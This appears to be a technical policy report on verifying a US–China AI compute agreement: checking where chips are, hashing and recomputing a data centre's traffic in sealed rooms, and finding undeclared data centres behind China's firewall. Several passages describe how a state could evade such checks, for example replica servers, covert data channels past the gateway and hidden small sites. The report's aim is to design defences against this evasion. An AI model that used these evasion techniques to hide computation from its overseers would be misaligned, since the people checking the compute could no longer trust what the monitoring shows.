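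In July the Act was heading for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip sales and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law, but as of 4 December it had not yet done so and the final text was still to come.

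Even then, it would cover only one side of an agreement. The committee's text applies to chips exported or moved within a foreign country, which leaves out all chips in the United States and those China makes for itself.

### Checks that need no network

Some methods work without any network connection. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the verifier picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate, where staff examine them and send them back. The proposal is for US export controls, but two parties to an agreement could use it to check each other's chips. The short deadline is meant to show that the chips were already in the country, but a plane can bring a chip from a neighbouring country overnight. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, whose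 records show where a parcel started.

The requests should not disrupt a data centre much, because operators swap out broken chips anyway. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. But breakdowns give an owner an excuse for a missing chip. At that rate a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, so the owner should have to hand over each dead chip, not just report that it failed.

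The number of requests follows from a simple formula. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing and the verifier asks for *k* chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 requests have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one of them. The total number of chips hardly affects this, so 300 requests work about as well for 200,000 chips as for 20,000. But 1% of a larger total is enough chips to train a model much faster. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about four years on the 200 chips missing from 20,000, but about a month on the 10,000 missing from a million. To have the same 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 missing chips among a million, the verifier would need about 3,000 requests.

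The verifier also needs to detect missing chips quickly, because a large training run can finish within a quarter. If the verifier spreads 300 requests evenly over a year, it makes 75 in each quarter. If 1% of the chips are missing, it then has only a 53% chance of detecting this in any one quarter.

The formula also assumes that the verifier samples from a complete list of chips. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central register of serial numbers and owners. It would cover exported Nvidia chips reasonably well, but it could not include chips that a country makes itself unless the country declares them.

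Fakes can defeat both return requests and ordinary inspections. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. During an inspection, one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

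An inspector who only read the stickers could have counted every replica as a real server. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the staff against names submitted beforehand, looking for tampered labels and checking that the equipment runs. They would confirm a sample by attestation from chips that are switched on. An inspector can do this with a laptop and a cable. If the laptop already holds the public keys, no data has to cross the border, so a firewall can't interfere. The inspector doesn't need to time the reply either, because the chip is in the same room. Inspectors worried about stolen keys could add a fingerprint test, which would take about 15 minutes of computing to test 300 chips one after another. They would still have to check that the cable led to the server in front of them.

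Inspectors also need access to the chips. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The year before, he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, which blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A sales contract could make blocking an inspection a breach, even without proof of smuggling. Rehman objects that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act could be announced in advance, which would give an owner time to fill empty racks.

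Checking chips by video is cheaper than visiting. An auditor can direct staff with a camera around the building and ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. But this needs a steady connection out of the country, and AI can now generate convincing live video of a room that doesn't exist. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than inspections, return requests or timing.

They would check timing first and send inspectors where the results look odd. This works in Malaysia, where most chips at their declared locations can respond quickly. If the only landmarks are across a slow or filtered border, every chip in the country looks odd, and inspectors can't use the timings to decide where to go. The verifier must then choose sites at random, which takes more visits, or persuade the host to accept landmarks in its territory.

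## Checking what a declared data centre runs behind another state's firewall

Once a verifier has confirmed that 20,000 chips are in a declared building, it still has to find out what they compute. The operator won't let foreign inspectors read its customers' questions or copy its weights, and the inspectors won't rely on its account of what the chips did. In two designs from 2026, devices at the site hash everything that passes in or out, and the operator keeps the data behind the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and computers in a sealed room check the matching data without showing it to anyone.

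*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that computes the hashes. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which covers the whole system around such a gateway. Nobody has built the gateway or the system.

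The MIRI proposal assumes a *covert adversary*, meaning a state that cheats only when it expects to get away with it. Checking a small random sample of the records can be enough, because such a state must escape detection every time it cheats.

### Following one question through the system

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot that runs at the declared site.

1. Before the site starts work, inspectors and the operator enclose the cluster. They agree which cables lead outside, remove all the others, and from then on watch the doors, the wiring and any unusual radio signals.
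2. The question arrives on one of the agreed cables and passes through a network tap, which copies it. The gateway sits just inside the point where the site removes the encryption that protected the question on the public internet. It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, which leaves little room for hidden messages.
3. A processor turns each group of packets into a 32-byte hash. The answer goes through the same treatment on its way out.
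4. The hashes go to the verifier, which notes when each one arrived. After that the operator can't change its account unnoticed.
5. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request or file.
6. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data into a sealed room at the site, whose computers have no links except a few monitored fibres.
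7. Those computers check that the data gives the challenged hash. They then run the declared model on the question again and compare the result with the recorded answer. They can also check whether the model is on an approved list, or whether the work was really inference.
8. The room sends a short finding to both parties at once. If nothing is wrong, it need contain only the challenged hashes.

An operator that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the challenge. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the operator may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room produce different results, nothing leaves the room until someone finds out why. Cankaya leaves the rules for such investigations to the negotiators. Those rules matter because an innocent mismatch, such as one caused by a cosmic ray flipping a bit, can look like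 cheating, just as an innocent loss of connection can. A device could also be rigged to leak a little information through deliberate faults, so the parties need to agree how many faults they will tolerate.

If an investigation doesn't settle the matter, the host can switch the chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats shutting down a whole facility as the last resort that makes control of declared sites reliable. A shutdown needs no network connection, but the person who carries it out answers to the host state. The paper covers only technical feasibility and doesn't address such conflicts over sovereignty.

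The checks could also run outside the facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, calls for a mutually verified data centre that can run checks without exposing private data. If one such centre served many sites, their confidential data would have to travel to it, possibly across a border. The MIRI proposal instead recommends a room inside each facility, perhaps as small as three server racks, so that not even encrypted copies of the data leave. This is a big advantage behind a closed border, because most of the evidence never has to pass through the firewall or comply with the host's laws on exporting data. But the parties would have many rooms to guard, and a leak from any of them would be serious because the verifier's computers inside handle model weights and customers' messages.

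Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement. A system called CIVET analysed the radiation from a warhead on simple, inspectable hardware and gave the inspectors only a pass or a fail.

### Glass instead of a jointly trusted chip

The hash processor reads the operator's unencrypted traffic, and each side has reason to distrust one supplied by the other. The operator's device could hash invented traffic, and the verifier's device could send the operator's secrets to the verifier. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but it may be impossible to build. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without altering its layout, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's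 account they failed with anything beyond the simplest circuits.

The gateway design relies on optical splitters instead. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres touch, so light entering one leaves through both. A splitter contains no logic to sabotage, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier supplies the hash processor. A splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, and the operator compares this with hashes computed from its own copy of the traffic to detect any extra data. The processor could still hide information in the timing of its signals or in the light itself, so the operator adds its own device, which receives the hashes and resends them at regular intervals. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device doesn't change the hashes. Each party therefore relies on its own electronics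 and on glass splitters that both can inspect.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the free parts of each packet. If one side chose these numbers, it could use them to pass messages, so each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

Recomputation needs more powerful hardware. The MIRI proposal treats any processor as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it made and assembled it at home. Hardly any country could strictly meet that rule for AI chips, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced ones. The proposal therefore pairs a small, simple computer that the party trusts with a fast AI chip that it doesn't. The trusted computer sends the chip the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so the chip can't fake a match. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have one such pair, and all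 three pairs have to agree before anything leaves the room.

The split between American and Chinese chip makers helps a little, because independently designed chips are unlikely to share a hidden flaw. It also creates work, because the three pairs must give identical results.

States can also distrust the hash functions used for verification, because a state that secretly knew how to make two files with the same hash could answer a challenge with the wrong file. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on SHA-256 and SHA-3, which the US standards agency NIST has approved. China and Russia have their own standards, SM3 and Streebog. Other states have reason to be suspicious of NIST's recommendations, because in 2014 it withdrew one for a random-number generator after documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had weakened it.

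The simplest remedy is to hash the traffic with both the American standard, SHA-256, and the Chinese standard, SM3. Each hash is 32 bytes, so using both doubles the size of the evidence, and a cheat would have to find a substitute file that matches the original under both functions. The United States and China also license trade in some encryption equipment, so an agreement would have to let the inspectors' devices through customs.

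### Why two runs of the same model differ

Recomputation works only if an honest rerun gives the recorded answer, and by default it often doesn't. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' questions together in a batch, and it orders the arithmetic differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same question can get a different answer an hour later.

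In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the type and number of chips also change the output, and that models which reason at length are especially affected, because a small early difference can change the whole chain of reasoning.

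One solution is deterministic software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers. It took 42 seconds to process a set of requests that the standard software finished in 26, though the team had made little effort to speed it up. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has since built on this work. DeepSeek uses deterministic software for its V4 model and reports minimal overhead.

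Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this approach requires new versions of the low-level code and slows the whole workload, even if only part of it needs to be repeatable. The objection to the slowdown is weaker for a treaty, because the operator doesn't know which answers the verifier will challenge and so must make all of them repeatable.

#### Measuring small differences

A verifier can also allow for small differences between reruns and check for ones too large to be innocent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this using the way a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, the number that determines the noise, they should almost always get the same token.

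The verifier feeds the recorded answer through the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating it. For each recorded token, it measures how much lower that token scores than the one it would have picked. In honest runs more than 98% of the tokens matched, so the gap was nearly always zero. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

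The team tested this on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. Some setups were honest but used different chips or software, and others were deliberately wrong. Within about 300 tokens, the method reliably recognised a model with 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. It took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to recognise a subtler form of compression. An operator might run a compressed model in place of the declared one because it needs less memory and computing, which could free chips for something else.

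The method was weaker when the hardware differed. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two types of Nvidia chip, their standard score for the largest model no longer detected the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher randomness setting. It detected them again when both sides used the same setup, or when the team gave more weight to rare, large differences.

Matching hardware could be difficult to arrange between the United States and China. American inspectors would need a licence to bring the latest Nvidia chips into a sealed room in China. If the site ran on Huawei's most advanced AI chips, inspectors might be unable to use the same ones, because the US government warned in 2025 that using those chips may break American export rules.

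#### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to verify inference without matching chips. It shows that ordinary inference software gives bit-identical results if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the model is spread over the chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. The first four rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but it can be recorded as one whole number per step. The only real randomness Cankaya found came from a few routines for compressed models, whose results depend on which part of the chip finishes first.

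He then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate numbers for one part of a small model, and he also validated a full pass through the model. A verifier with this program doesn't need an AI chip, and can use the rounding errors as evidence of which chips and software produced an answer.

The program covers only Nvidia chips and inference, and only models that use all their weights for every answer. Most of the strongest models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use a fraction of their weights at a time. Several of these gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on the same setup, but he has not yet imitated one. He has not imitated Huawei's chips either, though verifying an agreement with China would require it.

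Exact reruns also matter for the taps, because an operator can hide information in any variation the verifier has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that without exact reruns, the operator of a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case secretly send about 40 Mbit/s past the gateway, enough to move a terabyte in under three days.

### How many records to check

The formula for return requests also applies to records. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of them, a verifier that makes 3,200 random challenges has a 96% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>) of finding at least one false record. If the operator has misreported only 0.01%, the verifier needs 32,000 challenges for the same chance.

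The check takes little computing. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which three ordinary server processors could do in a day. Imitating another chip's rounding takes at least ten times as long, so about 30 processors would be needed to finish in a day.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is what 100 chips do, and 100 H100s would need about eight years for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A sample of 3,200 would therefore seem more than adequate for a rule about large training runs if every record represented the same amount of computing. But the formula only counts records, and one that describes a training job may represent far more computing than one that describes a chat. The verifier should choose records in proportion to the computing they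 claim, or a cheat could put a lot of work into a few false entries.

Sampling can also show only that the records are accurate, not that they are complete. If the chips do hidden work and send nothing out, every record can be correct. The gateway makes it hard to get the results out, but it doesn't stop the work. To find hidden work, the verifier has to add up the computation the declared jobs should have used and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

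A verifier may also need to check an operator's claim that some chips were idle. It can fill their memory with random data, leaving no room for another model, and then ask for random pieces of the data against a deadline to check that it is still there. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours if it includes their disks. Electrical measurements could supply a separate check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a laboratory test on a single Nvidia chip, using a sensor clamped to the power supply.

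### What nobody has tested

Most of the parts needed to check a data centre's network traffic already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 400 Gbit/s using an eighth of its capacity.

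Nobody has put these parts together. The team's own simulation of the gateway handled 39 Mbit/s, some 2,500 times too slow for a single 100 Gbit/s link, though it was written in Python, a slow language, to test the logic. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The MIRI proposal lists much else that is missing:

- a traffic cleaner whose logic nobody can reprogram
- a safe way to install the verifier's equipment in someone else's building and supply it with power
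- an alarm that a hostile state can't silence
- enclosures that factories can turn out in large numbers, since technicians assemble the filters for today's secret facilities mostly by hand
- attacks by independent specialists on the whole system.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of a site's traffic a verifier could account for by recomputation. Besides users' questions and the model's answers, the cables carry software updates, file transfers and engineers' remote sessions. If these make up much of the traffic, the verifier has to either restrict them or accept that much will go unexplained.

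The biggest gap is in verifying training, because most proposed agreements would limit training runs. For inference, an enclosure can be as small as a few hundred chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the enclosure has to hold all of them, or the verifier has to tap the fast internal cables as well. To check a run, the verifier would take a saved copy of the weights, repeat some of the training steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. The bit-exact tests did not cover training, and training software has more routines whose results vary at random than inference software does. Deterministic replacements exist, and according to Cankaya leading developers already prefer them.

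According to the Oxford report, verifying work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. That estimate seems reasonable for inference on Nvidia chips but is optimistic for training on Chinese chips.

### How much evidence has to cross the border

A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12,500 megabytes a second. If the gateway computes one 32-byte hash for each megabyte, the hashes amount to

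12,500 × 32 bytes = 400,000 bytes per second, or 3.2 Mbit/s.

That is about 35 GB a day. An inspector could carry a month's worth, about a terabyte, in a pocket.

A large site would produce more hash data. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with enough packaging around each token that the site sends out 40 gigabytes a second. At one hash per megabyte, the hashes would come to about 10 Mbit/s, or 110 GB a day. Cankaya and colleagues estimate far more, 200 petabytes a year, because they deliberately assume the worst case of a separate hash for every token.

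Hashing messages in larger groups produces fewer hashes, but the verifier has to recompute more data for each challenge. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the verifier would have to recheck the whole month. A megabyte holds about 5,000 of the team's single-token messages, which take very little work to recheck. Grouping messages also protects customers, because a single token would be even easier to guess from its hash than a phone number.

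The operator has to store much more than the verifier does. In the team's worst case, the operator keeps 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The gateway can condense the hashes much further by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. This last value, called a Merkle root, would change if any of the day's billion or so hashes changed. To answer a challenge, the operator supplies the chosen hash and about 30 others, roughly a kilobyte in all, from which the verifier can recompute the root. One root a minute comes to 46 kilobytes a day. A single daily root is 64 characters long, short enough for an inspector to read out over the telephone.

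The hashes still have to reach the verifier before the operator knows which ones it will have to explain. Cankaya leaves open where the verifier should be, but suggests a representative in or near the facility. Behind another state's firewall, the verifier's location largely determines whether the system works, because a recorder abroad depends on an international link that the host state can slow or cut, while a locked recorder at the site, with its own clock, receives the hashes over a few metres of fibre.

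| Step | Does it need a live international connection? |
|---|---|
| Enclose the site and check its cables | No, but inspectors and their equipment have to get into the country |
| Copy, clean and hash the traffic | No |
| Deliver the hashes on time | Only if the recorder is abroad |
| Store the data and write the manifest | No |
| Choose the challenges | No, if inspectors draw them on site; otherwise a short message that can wait |
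| Recompute in the sealed room | No |
| Report the finding | A short message that can wait for days |
| Raise an alarm about tampering | Yes, if the verifier wants to react within hours |

Most of the procedure therefore works without the internet, which is unusual among methods for checking AI agreements, but it needs inspectors on site. If the host expels them, the taps may keep hashing, but nobody can confirm that the enclosure is intact.

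The host's agents could also destroy or remove an on-site recorder, but the verifier would notice. If the gateway signs a running summary of everything it has hashed, the host can't drop an hour from the record unnoticed. Sending the roots abroad whenever a link is available adds a copy that the host can't reach.

### Whether the host's firewall helps

A verifier might hope to monitor traffic at the firewall instead of at every data centre. In Iran, for example, one state firm runs the foreign gateways, so the verifier might need to tap only a handful of crossings.

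The verifier couldn't rely on the firewall to monitor the data centre's traffic, because the firewall belongs to the state being checked. The verifier would have to check the firewall's logs like any other declaration from that state. If the verifier installed its own taps there, they would copy the entire population's foreign traffic, which no government is likely to allow. Most of that traffic would be encrypted, and little of it would come from the data centre.

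The firewall is also at the wrong boundary for verification, because the state being checked is already inside it. A laboratory in Beijing can send training data to a site in Guizhou and get the finished weights back without any of it crossing the national border. Only a tap at the edge of the cluster can catch that traffic.

A site is easier to enclose when it has few cables, since each one needs a tap and someone to watch it. A government that runs a firewall is used to giving orders to network operators and can make a site give up its spare connections, but any government that has signed the agreement could give the same order. The number of cables also depends mostly on the site's work. Cankaya and colleagues' 100,000-chip site would send out 320 Gbit/s, which takes at least four 100 Gbit/s links even if every customer is in the same country. Closing the national border would reduce only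 the foreign part of that traffic.

As a second defence against leaks, the firewall protects the operator's secrets, but it adds nothing to the verifier's assurance.

The verifier has to weigh these small benefits against the trouble a firewall can cause. The host can use the firewall to delay or discard the verifier's messages and to see when they are sent. Digital signatures would reveal any altered message, but they can't prevent blocking. If the recorder were kept abroad, blocked messages would leave gaps in the hashes that the verifier couldn't explain, unless the host kept an allowlisted link of a few Mbit/s open.

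## Finding undeclared data centres from outside a closed network

Taps and sealed rooms let a verifier check what the chips in a declared building did, but not whether the state left a second building off its list. To find that building, the verifier has to look for the traces any data centre leaves, such as heat, electricity use, deliveries, paperwork and staff. Only some of these traces reach a foreign observer over the internet, so a closed network hides only part of the evidence.

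### Heat and electricity

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues large data centres, looks for cooling units, backup generators and substations in satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the group counts the cooling units and their fans and uses a model to estimate power from the count. The power figure then helps the group estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts (MW) and 199,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of that many H100 chips) for one site in Nebraska.

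A photograph doesn't show whether the chips are running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes how SynMax, a company that sells monitoring services, flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50 MW building that was supposed to have started up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place but the whole roof was cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet in use. A state hiding a data centre would not allow a drone to fly over it.

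Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, but they miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits into roughly 2,000 square metres and needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings so small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. The 10 MW figure is based on one program for spotting data centres in images. The program found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images, so the true limit may be lower.

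The limit also applies to power rather than computing capacity, so a site too small to notice can do more work as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,400 at Omaha's present efficiency.

Electricity records offer another clue, because a data centre's consumption barely changes between day and night. The same is true of cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. A foreign verifier would need to get grid data from the host's utilities or, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests, through espionage. A site that generates its own power may not appear in those records.

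### Chip sales and paperwork

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and several small sites can work together as one data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million (78%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the buildings that house 15% of them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million chips to China without naming the companies that own them.

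Sales records are most reliable for the first sale. US rules already require exporters to trace who ends up with a chip, but enforcement is patchy when chips pass through resellers and distributors, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Customs data can show legal imports of chips, but not smuggled chips or those China makes itself.

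Public documents can help connect chips to an address. Companies apply for building permits, publish tenders for servers, report investments to shareholders and advertise for technicians. In their papers, researchers sometimes name the cluster they used. These sources can reveal even small clusters, since a university may announce one with a hundred chips, but they rarely reveal a site whose owner wants to hide it. In 2021, researchers at CSET identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records of the Chinese military and defence companies. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence gathered from public sources, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centres in China.

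*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that monitoring from outside can show another state's investment in computing and power only in broad terms. A verifier who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are computing.

### What China no longer shows foreigners

People outside China can't open many of the Chinese government websites where such documents might appear. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official government websites from home internet connections in 14 countries. More than half were inaccessible. About 10% of the total deliberately blocked foreign visitors, usually by rejecting foreign IP addresses or by withholding the site's address from foreign users in the domain name system. Overloaded links and fragmented infrastructure explained most of the remaining 40%.

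The blocking was concentrated in certain provinces and prefectures, so it looks more like the work of individual local governments than a national policy. The distinction matters little to a researcher who needs a particular city's land records. A better connection might get past a network bottleneck, but getting past deliberate blocking requires a computer with a Chinese IP address, which may expose whoever runs it to the Chinese authorities. The figures don't show how quickly access is getting worse.

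Commercial databases have restricted foreign access too. From April 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese library of academic papers, suspended many foreign universities' access to four collections: dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the census. That spring Wind, a financial data company, cut some foreign clients off from company registration details such as shareholders. The Wall Street Journal reported that studies by American think tanks, including CSET, based on Chinese public sources had helped prompt the restrictions. An inspectorate can therefore lose access to a source by publishing what it finds there, so it should save copies of important records before it announces anything.

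China filtered internet traffic at its border throughout, and these restrictions required no new kind of firewall because website operators and database companies refused foreign visitors themselves. How far a country's network is separated from the rest of the internet is therefore a poor guide to how much of its paperwork outsiders can read.

### Scanning for exposed AI servers

On an open network, anyone can search for computers running AI models. On a fast link, a scanning program can try to connect to every public address in the older IPv4 system in less than an hour and record which ones answer. Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from its own computer. If the owner changes that setting carelessly, any stranger can get a list of the models on that computer.

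In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Slightly more than 30% were in China. The total may count some machines more than once, since home connections often change address. Such counts also depend heavily on the method. A few months earlier, Cisco's security team had found only about 1,100 by searching Shodan, a public index of internet-connected devices, and only about a fifth of those had models ready to use.

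China's large share of these exposed servers shows that its filter does not hide them from foreign scanners. An allowlisted border would hide any server not on an approved connection, and disconnection would hide them all. Verifiers would then lose one of the few direct measures of how open-weight models spread. The loss would matter much less in the search for secret data centres, because most exposed machines are small and a laboratory hiding a training run is unlikely to leave its servers exposed.

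### Insiders and intelligence agencies

International inspectors have usually needed someone to tell them where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) appears to identify suspect nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA uses satellite images to plan inspections and check what states declare. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and public information as supplements to whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

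AI projects may be harder to find than nuclear ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that only data centres and chips have a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and sting operations to catch people willing to join one.

The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know and how safely they can speak. Suppose 2,000 people know that a site is illegal, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it each year. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 86%. If fear and blocked websites reduce each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one report falls to about 18%. Both individual chances are invented, and real insiders influence one another, but the calculation shows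 how much a closed network could reduce reporting even if the same number of people know. A state can also limit how many people know by telling technicians that they are maintaining an ordinary data centre.

A whistleblower behind a filtered border can use a VPN, though the state may notice the connection. An allowlisted border blocks foreign reporting sites unless the state approves them, and few people would trust a site their own government had approved. The remaining options are embassies and foreign travel, which governments and employers can restrict. DeepSeek reportedly held some of its researchers' passports in 2025.

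Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or recruit agents, but other parties to an agreement may not believe what a rival's agency tells them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will fill public information with noise and make human sources more important. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. A state that monitors its whole network would have plenty of data for such predictions.

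| Source | Smallest site it is likely to reveal | Legal split | Filtered border | Allowlisted border | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100s | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Foreign chip makers' sales records | Any size, but often not the address | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Host's electricity records | About 10,000 H100s | Needs the host's help or espionage | Same | Same | Same, and harder to get out |
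| Permits, tenders, filings, papers | Any size, if the owner isn't hiding it | Some databases closed | Many sites unreachable | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Scans of exposed servers | One server | Works | Mostly works | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Whistleblowers | Any size | Legal risk | Needs a VPN | Needs travel or an embassy | Same |

### How much could stay hidden

Published estimates more often address how much computing a state could hide than how likely it is to be caught. Koopmanschap and Barten subtract the chips with known owners from the total, assume that much of the remainder is also traceable, and conclude that about a million chips may be unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Most sites of 10,000 H100s should be detectable if the state doesn't try to hide them. If it does, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of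 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips under mutual inspection. The group estimates that China could still divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of chips.

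The estimate assumes that the US government carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It excludes the chance of discovering the project later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis considerably.

The percentages are less reassuring than they sound because they are shares of the whole world's chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 15% of them were in China, its share in Pilz and colleagues' data, China would have 30 million, and the hidden 1.5 million would be 5% of its total. Running at 40% of peak speed, the hidden chips would complete a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run in less than five hours.

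The estimate can be redone for a verifier that can't read Chinese records. In the scenario, the two governments find the biggest data centres by their size and power use, and trace the remaining chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Satellite images and foreign companies' records would still be available if China closed its network. The verifier would lose Chinese tenders, company filings and the customer lists of Chinese chip makers. Nobody has published the share of chips that only these records could locate, but the effect of different shares is easy to calculate:

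hidden compute = 1.5 million + 30 million × share that only Chinese records could locate.

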